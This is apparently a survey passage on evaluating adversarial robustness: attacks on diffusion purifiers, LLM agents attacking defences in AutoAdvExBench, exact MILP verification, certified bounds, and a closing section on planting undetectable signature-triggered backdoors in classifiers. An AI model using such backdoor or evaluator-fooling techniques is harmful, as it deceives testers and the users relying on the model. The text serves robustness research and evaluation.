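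Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argued that a single test understates the risk from attackers who submit the same image repeatedly. They counted an image as robust only if none of ten purifications led to an error. Kassis and colleagues used this rule and a majority vote on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Gradient | All ten correct | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
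| DiffPure | Full, from Wang and colleagues | 36.91% | – |
| DiffPure | Full, corrected | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP | Full, from Wang and colleagues | 31.05% | – |
| GDMP | Full, corrected | 7.03% | 16.80% |

The earlier full-gradient attack did worse than BPDA, which ignores the purifier's derivative. That alone should have prompted a search for bugs. The earlier attack also used PGD, while the corrected version used AutoAttack, so the difference between their results may not be due to the gradient alone.

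The 17.19% robust accuracy for DiffPure applies to a system that lets an attacker try ten times, such as a login check that then blocks the account. A spammer may be able to try far more often, and with enough tries almost any small failure rate is enough to beat a random defence. The 39.45% applies to a defence that votes, which takes ten times as much computation. A paper that reports a single "robust accuracy" for a random defence should state which rule it used.

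The two groups also disagree about averaging. Wang and colleagues argue that a global average can mix useful gradients with misleading ones from purifications that are hard to fool, so their attack concentrates on the vulnerable ones. Kassis and colleagues reply that an accurate gradient can change how the purifier behaves, so no fixed set of vulnerable purifications exists. When they reran the selective attack with corrected gradients, majority-vote accuracy was about the same as with plain averaging on DiffPure and 8.6 points higher on GDMP, where the selective attack was therefore weaker. But under the all-ten rule on DiffPure, accuracy was 10.16% with the selective attack and 17.19% with plain averaging. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to chance. This one amounts to 18 of 256 images, which is more than twice the standard error even if the two results are treated as coming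 from separate samples, so selective averaging may still help an attacker who needs only one success.

Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that changes neighbouring pixels together, because the purifier's noise easily hides changes to individual pixels. It left DiffPure with about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with a majority vote. The attack limits a measure of visual similarity rather than the largest pixel change, so it doesn't refute a claim of robustness to pixel changes of up to 8/255. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy under this attack for two standard diffusion purifiers and substantially better results for its own. But the attack wasn't designed for TARO's procedure, and one that was could lower its accuracy further.

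Few groups have the computing power for such tests. *Keep It Real* describes an attack with full gradients on a purifier that used only nine denoising steps. The attack processed 16 images a day on each A100, a data-centre processor, and ran on two of them for two days, which is enough for about 64 images. With that sample size, the 95% sampling interval around an accuracy of 50% extends 12 percentage points either way. One shortcut is to train a second network to imitate the defence and use that network's gradient. This had worked on a compressor, but on the purifier it did no better than random noise.

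### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

The 2024 defence "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" combined several sources of difficulty for attackers. It gives the network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and merges the predictions of different layers. Perturbations aimed at a class also resembled objects of that class, which made the defence's gradients look convincing to people. Researchers had seen the same resemblance in truly robust networks, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues had cited it as one reason to trust a defence they could only partly break.

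The re-evaluation later that year found that this apparent robustness came from severe gradient masking. Randomness was only part of the cause, so the evaluators had to account for how the defence merges its predictions as well as average over random draws. Known adaptive techniques were enough to do this. The case weakens the argument from appearance, because a perturbation can look like the target class even when the attack has missed much smaller or more effective ones.

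### Can a program do the adapting?

Tramèr and colleagues argue informally that no automated tool can evaluate every defence, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it. AutoAttack covered four of the thirteen defences they studied, and only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. Their argument applies to a fixed attack, but it is less convincing for a program that can read a defence's code and write a new attack, as a human evaluator does.

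AutoAdvExBench, built by Carlini and colleagues, tests how well language-model agents can attack defences. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return versions of the images perturbed within a fixed budget. The benchmark includes 51 implementations from research projects and 24 from a self-study course, the latter rewritten to be easy to analyse. An attack succeeds if it cuts accuracy by more than half.

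In the conference version, from July 2025, Carlini and colleagues report these success rates:

| Agent | Simplified defences | Real research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The first two agents were almost equally good on the simplified defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real ones. Success on the simplified defences is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will cope with real code.

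An earlier version of the paper shows at which of four successive stages agents got stuck. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running on an input, made 22 differentiable, tried FGSM on 13 and extended it to PGD on 11. Many failures were ordinary programming problems, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. Other failures involved the repairs described above. In one case, the agent replaced a non-differentiable operation with a made-up gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction. Showing an agent a published attack on the same defence did not help much.

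These results describe models from the first half of 2025 and probably understate what current models can do. The best success rate on real code rose from 21% in the March version to 37% in July. Some of the defences may be truly robust, so a perfect attacker might not reach 100%. The success criterion is also fairly crude, because it counts a network with 80% accuracy without an attack and 38% under attack as broken, even if its designers claimed exactly 38% under attack.

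### Does the result depend on who runs the attack?

If every defence gets a different attack, the results may reflect the evaluators' skill as much as the defences' robustness. This is a serious objection to ranking defences, since a closely studied defence can look worse than a less robust one that has received little study. Small details of an attack can also change the result. To test a defence that detects adversarial audio, Tramèr and colleagues used almost the same attack as the defence's designers had described. The designers' version sometimes failed even with no limit on the perturbation, while the version Tramèr and colleagues used always succeeded.

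The objection is much weaker against a successful attack, because checking the perturbations takes far less skill than finding them. Tramèr and colleagues offered their code or adversarial examples to the designers of all thirteen defences, and twelve groups confirmed that the attacks worked.

Failed attacks are harder to judge, because the evaluator has to explain why further effort would probably not help. For the defence with one detector per class, Tramèr and colleagues noted that the defence and their attack were both simple, and that doubling the PGD steps and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. Readers can judge such reasons for themselves if the evaluator also publishes the ideas that failed.

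Agents could make effort more equal, since an evaluator can give every defence the same agent, time and computing budget. In the earlier AutoAdvExBench tests, a full run over all 75 defences took 24 to 56 hours on one graphics processor, and the language model cost between about $0.50 and $4 per defence. But equal effort doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. The 16 TensorFlow defences survived because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in the version of the library those defences used, a failure unrelated to the classifiers' robustness.

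## How much attacks miss when the exact answer is known

A tester who runs an attack usually can't tell how many adversarial examples it missed. For some small ReLU networks, an exact verifier can either find an adversarial example within the budget or prove that none exists for every test image. Testers can then count an attack's misses by comparing its results with the verifier's.

### Exact verification as an integer program

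Tjeng and colleagues wrote the verification problem as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The weighted sums in a network are already linear, so only the ReLUs need special treatment.

Suppose a ReLU receives an input v that always lies between l and u for the perturbations allowed, and call its output h. If u is at most 0, the unit is always off and h = 0. If l is at least 0, it is always on and h = v. Otherwise the unit is undecided, and the verifier gives it a binary variable a, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off:

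h ≥ v, h ≥ 0, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ v − l(1 − a).

When a = 0, the second and third constraints force h to be 0. When a = 1, the first and fourth force h to equal v. The remaining constraints keep each pixel within the budget and its valid range, and require some wrong class to have a higher logit than the true one. Any solution is an adversarial example, and a proof that none exists certifies robustness within the budget. The solver can also find the minimum distortion by minimising the size of the perturbation.

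The solver first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program that is easy to solve. This relaxed problem allows outputs that the network can't produce. With l = −1, u = 3 and v = 0, the true output is 0, but setting a to 0.25 allows any output up to 0.75. If even the relaxed problem has no solution, the image is robust. If its solution is one the network can't produce, the solver picks an undecided unit, solves one problem with the unit on and another with it off, and repeats. This is called branch and bound. In the worst case the work doubles with every undecided unit, as expected for an NP-hard problem.

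Tight values of l and u save much of this work by settling more units in advance. Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough bounds by interval arithmetic, which treats the inputs to each unit as independent, and use slower linear programs only for units that the rough bounds don't settle. They also account for the fact that the input stays close to the original image. When they ignored this in computing the bounds for one MNIST network, the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

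The number of undecided units affects the cost more than the size of the network does. These are averages for four MNIST networks at an l-infinity budget of 0.1:

| Network | ReLUs | Undecided | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |
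| One hidden layer, certified training | 500 | 298 | 312 |

Certified training minimises a computed upper bound on the worst loss within the budget, and tends to leave few units undecided. For the first network, the solver settled more than 95% of the images without branching, and the whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors. The smallest network was the slowest because more than half its units were undecided and the solver could not rule out any wrong class in advance. The solver reached the 20-minute limit on 16% of the images for that network.

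The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested had 107,496 ReLUs, and the solver timed out on only 0.31% of its images. Solvers do not do this well on all networks of this size. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) explains that larger networks, and networks not trained for certification, have so many undecided ReLUs that fixing one barely simplifies the problem.

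### What PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD on the same networks. The table gives error rates, so the attack's figure is a lower bound on the true one. The last column is the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed, counting only images that the network classifies correctly without an attack:

| Data and budget | No attack | PGD | Exact | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
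| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 15–18% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 18–23% |

Results are given as ranges where the solver ran out of time on some images. The four MNIST networks have the same architecture, but each was trained with a certified method for its own budget, so the rising share of misses reflects both larger budgets and different networks.

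The percentage-point gap between an attack's result and the exact answer can make the attack look better than it is. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the gap for PGD was about one point, but the network already misclassified 72.93% of the images without an attack. Among the remaining images, PGD missed roughly one in five of those that were vulnerable.

These figures don't give a general miss rate for gradient attacks. Most of the networks had certified training, which fixes many ReLUs as active or inactive around each image and so makes the network more nearly linear there. That may make errors easier for PGD to find. But the result was similar on a small fully connected network with adversarial training, where PGD found an error rate of 9.03% and the exact rate was 9.74%. PGD is also weaker than today's standard attack suites, such as AutoAttack, which came within 0.4 percentage points of the certified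 accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network for which that comparison was available.

Tjeng and colleagues grouped vulnerable images by their exact minimum distortion. PGD with one random start nearly always succeeded when this distortion was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distortion approached the budget. PGD finds an adversarial example only if it starts at a point from which the gradient steps lead to one, and there are probably fewer such points when the nearest adversarial example is barely inside the budget.

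A test at a slightly larger budget can therefore be informative, because if accuracy falls steeply just beyond the stated budget, many images have errors nearby, some of which may lie inside the budget. Tjeng and colleagues also warn that someone could exploit this weakness by training a network so that as many adversarial examples as possible lie just within the budget. The network would look robust to PGD but still be vulnerable.

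### A digit that survived ten restarts

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example of a miss in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They attacked an image of a handwritten eight with a perturbation budget of 0.1, using PGD with 200 steps and ten random restarts. The network, trained with a certified method, still classified the worst image PGD found as an eight. An exact solver then found a perturbation within the same budget that caused the network to classify the image as a two.

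They plotted the loss in the plane containing the original image, PGD's best attempt and the solver's adversarial example, and gave two reasons for PGD's failure. First, the adversarial region occupied only a corner of the allowed area in this plane. Steps that are too long, each followed by a projection back onto the budget, can bounce between the edges without reaching such a corner. Second, the gradient pointed towards a different side over much of the area, so most starting points led away from the adversarial region.

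A step size that shrinks during the run, as in APGD, can fix the bouncing but not a gradient that points the wrong way. Extra restarts help with a misleading gradient only if one of them lands in the right part of the budget. The case proves that 2,000 gradient steps can miss an error on a small network, but Gowal and colleagues chose it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

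### Searching one linear region at a time

An attack can use the structure of a ReLU network without checking every combination of active and inactive units. Within one linear region, finding the nearest misclassified input is a convex quadratic program for l2 distance and a linear program for l1 and l-infinity distances. Each hidden ReLU adds one linear constraint, and together these constraints keep the solution inside the region. Solving the program for every region would give the exact minimum distortion, but there are far too many regions to do this.

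Moving from each region to its neighbour doesn't work well either, because the best point in a region usually lies where many of its faces meet, so there can be a huge number of neighbouring regions. Croce and Hein sample random points near the adversarial examples found so far and solve the problem in the region around each point. They keep a small pool of examples up to 1.5 times as far from the original input as the best one, so that the search doesn't narrow too early to one part of the boundary. With their settings, the search checks at most 1,531 regions.

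The region search matched the exact minimum distortion for all 50 MNIST images tested on each of two tiny networks, one with 50 hidden units and one with 65. The Carlini–Wagner attack's perturbations were on average 3% and 7% larger than the minimum on the two networks, and up to 45% larger on individual images. DeepFool's were 12% and 14% larger on average. The region search took about two seconds per image or less, while the researchers' own version of the exact method took more than 1,000 seconds.

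Croce and Hein had no exact answers for larger networks. The region search found smaller perturbations than the Carlini–Wagner attack on average for 16 of 18 networks, but on one MNIST network its perturbations were at least 5% larger for 79 images. Six more runs, each starting from the previous result, found smaller perturbations than Carlini–Wagner for 24 of those 79. Finding every minimum on a tiny network therefore doesn't guarantee finding them on a larger one.

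Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack*, made the search about a thousand times faster and ran it on a network with 2.9 million units. Much of the speedup comes from two changes. The new solver runs on a graphics processor and computes what it needs by running the network forwards and backwards, so it never stores the full list of constraints. It also works on the dual problem, whose value is always a lower bound on the distance to the nearest error in the region. Once that bound exceeds the best distance found so far, the search can abandon the region.

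The improvement was largest on the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. These are the accuracies on 500 test images:

| l2 budget | PGD, 10,000 starts | Carlini–Wagner, 100,000 iterations | Region search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 87.8% | 88.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 74.8% | 77.6% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 24.8% | 53.8% | 0.4% |

At a budget of 2.0, the two gradient attacks found no adversarial examples for more than half the images, although nearly all the images had them. The network was trained to resist l-infinity perturbations, so this result doesn't refute its designers' claim.

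Part of the improvement may come from where the region search starts. It begins with training images from other classes and moves along the line from each one to the original image until it reaches the decision boundary, much like the boundary walk of Brendel and colleagues. That gradient-based walk had a median perturbation of 1.15 on this network, and the region search's median in the table is between 1.0 and 1.5.

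The region search was less impressive in other tests. On one l2-trained MNIST network, PGD with 10,000 starts reduced accuracy to five points below what the region search achieved. On CIFAR-10, the region search stayed within 1.4 points of the best attack in the main comparison, but Carlini–Wagner did slightly better on average. On the 2.9-million-unit network, region search and PGD with 1,000 starts gave accuracies within three points of each other on 100 images. Attacking 500 CIFAR-10 images took 150 hours with region search and 55 with Carlini–Wagner, while PGD took 18 hours for each budget. The extra time is easiest to justify when other attacks give conflicting results.

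### Searching activation patterns by branch and bound

A branch-and-bound verifier also searches for adversarial examples. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) describes one that splits an undecided ReLU into its on and off cases and uses a relaxed network to compute a lower bound on the margin in each. The verifier then runs the real network on the input at which the relaxed network reaches that bound. If the real network misclassifies this input, the verifier has found an adversarial example and can stop.

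*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang et al., 2022) turns branch and bound, a verification procedure, into an attack called BaB-Attack. An attack needs to find only one error, so it can skip unpromising cases that a verifier would have to rule out. BaB-Attack does this with beam search, which keeps only a limited number of promising activation patterns at each stage.

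BaB-Attack also collects promising inputs from ordinary attacks that need little computation. It uses the activation patterns of these inputs to fix many units at once, or to search among similar patterns. In conference slides, Zhang contrasts this with general integer-programming solvers, which can be slow because they use neither GPUs nor the results of such attacks.

Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack on images that no verifier in the study could certify and that had survived both AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. BaB-Attack found adversarial examples for some of these images, and it succeeded more often and took less time than attacks based on general solvers. The result shows that strong attack suites can miss adversarial examples, but not how often they do so on ordinary test images, because these images were chosen for their difficulty.

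### Certificates for larger networks

When an exact answer takes too much computation, a verifier can instead compute a larger set that contains every possible output. In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) do this by replacing each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative with its convex relaxation. A solver obtains the same relaxation by letting the ReLU's binary variable *a* take any value between 0 and 1.

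The relaxation's errors can build up from layer to layer. For ordinary MNIST networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 units, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified l-infinity distance was less than half the true minimum distortion. A verifier might therefore certify such a network only up to 0.05 when it is robust up to 0.1.

Interval bound propagation is simpler and looser. It gives each unit a centre μ and a radius r, and passes both through a layer with weights W and constants b:

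new μ = Wμ + b, new r = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −3 and a constant of 1, and its inputs have centres 0.5 and 0.2 and radii of 0.1. Its value then lies between 0.9 and 1.9. A ReLU simply applies to both ends of the interval. The method forgets how units depend on one another. If two units both equal the same pixel, their difference is always zero, but interval bounds allow it to vary.

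Gowal and colleagues showed that training can make even these loose interval bounds useful. They gradually increased the perturbation budget during training and penalised the worst logits that the intervals allowed, so the network learned weights for which the intervals were fairly tight. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, interval bounds alone certified 31.56% of the test images, and a slower cascade of exact and relaxed solvers certified 32.04%. Accuracy under PGD was 34.77%, so the true robust accuracy is known to within three percentage points.

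Interval training lowered accuracy without an attack to 49.49%. The loss of accuracy was even clearer on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with a budget of 1/255. There, the interval-trained network classified 15.96% correctly without an attack and 9.12% under PGD, and had certificates for 6.13%. An adversarially trained network classified 48.48% correctly without an attack and 29.97% under PGD, but had no useful certificate.

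Randomised smoothing can certify much larger models because it treats the network as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier that outputs whichever class the original network most often chooses when Gaussian noise is added to the input. If that class has a probability of at least p, and p is above 1/2, no l2 perturbation shorter than

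R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In the worst case, the original network's boundary is a flat plane perpendicular to the perturbation. A perturbation of length R then lowers the probability to exactly 1/2. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is about 1.16.

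A tester must estimate p by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, the tester can conclude only that p is above about 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at an l2 radius of 0.5. This guarantee is much weaker in the l-infinity norm, because for an image with 150,528 input numbers, that radius covers every l-infinity perturbation only up to 0.5/√150,528, or about 0.33/255.

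Recent verifiers still involve a trade-off between generality and tight results. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that branch and bound can handle any network that has a suitable bounding method, including networks without ReLUs. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) adapts the order in which a verifier explores the resulting tree of cases. A better order can save time, but it doesn't remove the exponential worst case.

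Larger certified networks usually have an architecture or training method that suits the verifier, like the 2025 image classifiers with block reflector orthogonal layers. Certification can still fail completely, as when interval bounds certified none of the documents for the 2026 text classifier built on Mamba. None of the methods described here gives an exact answer for networks as large as those at the top of RobustBench.

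### Which side of the gap is loose?

When certified accuracy is lower than accuracy under attack, the attack may have missed errors, the verifier may have missed proofs, or both. Both happened with Tjeng and colleagues' 500-unit network. PGD found errors on 11.51% of inputs, while the exact solver found them on 14.36% before its time ran out, so PGD missed at least 2.85 percentage points. The solver could not rule out an error rate as high as 30.81%.

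Much of the remaining gap probably came from unfinished proofs. Of the 10,000 images, an older verifier designed for the way this network was trained certified 372 on which the solver had timed out. Combining both verifiers' certificates lowers the upper bound on the error rate under attack from 30.81% to 27.09%. Tjeng and colleagues then set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's to zero. The error rate without an attack rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the bounds on the error rate under attack narrowed to 15.03% and 18.26%. The pruned network is much easier to verify and behaves similarly, but it is a different classifier.

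Sometimes a weak attack accounts for most of the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. Croce and colleagues used an l2 budget of 2.0 to test an MNIST network trained to have l-infinity certificates. PGD with 10,000 starts left accuracy at 27.0%, and region search lowered it to 4.8%. If a verifier had certified none of the images, the gap for PGD would have been 27 points, at least 22 of them due to adversarial examples that PGD missed.

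Researchers need to report how they count solver timeouts. Gowal and colleagues count them as errors when computing certified accuracy. Their 4.5-point gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.4, may therefore include robust images that the solver did not finish checking.

The two figures must also come from the same network. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack, and Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04% accuracy for their own network at the same budget. The difference of almost 42 points doesn't measure the weakness of the attack or the verifier, because the networks differ in size, training data and training method.

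### Errors that no efficient search can find

More computation would eventually settle every undecided image, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, the amount needed can be far beyond any practical attacker. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs a classification task in which adversarial examples exist but, under those assumptions, no efficient algorithm finds them.

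One version of the construction uses digital signatures, which are strings that anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can produce efficiently. Every genuine input carries a signature, and the classifier reports tampering if the signature doesn't match the rest of the input. An attacker who changes the input therefore has to forge a new signature. A valid one exists, and trying every possible string would find it, but no efficient attacker can find it without breaking the signature scheme.

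This protects only inputs that come with signatures, and ordinary photographs don't have them. Garg and colleagues also prove a converse, that a task can have such a gap between efficient and unlimited attackers only if some problems in NP are hard on average. That is a stronger condition than exact verification being hard in the worst case.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) instead uses signatures to hide a backdoor from the tester. A dishonest trainer adds a hidden check to an ordinary classifier. If tiny changes to the input encode a valid signature, the classifier gives an answer of the trainer's choice, so the trainer can change the classification of any input by altering it slightly. Without the secret key, a tester who can only query the original and modified classifiers can't feasibly find an input on which they differ.

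AutoAttack could therefore report the same robust accuracy for both classifiers, even if the original is robust and the modified one has an adversarial example next to every input. An attacker who reads the modified classifier's weights might find the signature check, but this would not help them forge a signature, because the check uses only the public key.

A second construction, for certain networks with random features, also hides the backdoor from someone who has all the weights and training data. A sound verifier cannot certify an input that has an adversarial example within the budget. If it were efficient and could certify the clean networks, it would therefore distinguish them from the backdoored ones, which is infeasible under the construction's hardness assumptions. Efficient, sound verifiers must then fail on the clean networks, even if those networks are robust. Randomised smoothing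 avoids this obstacle only by certifying a different classifier in place of the network.
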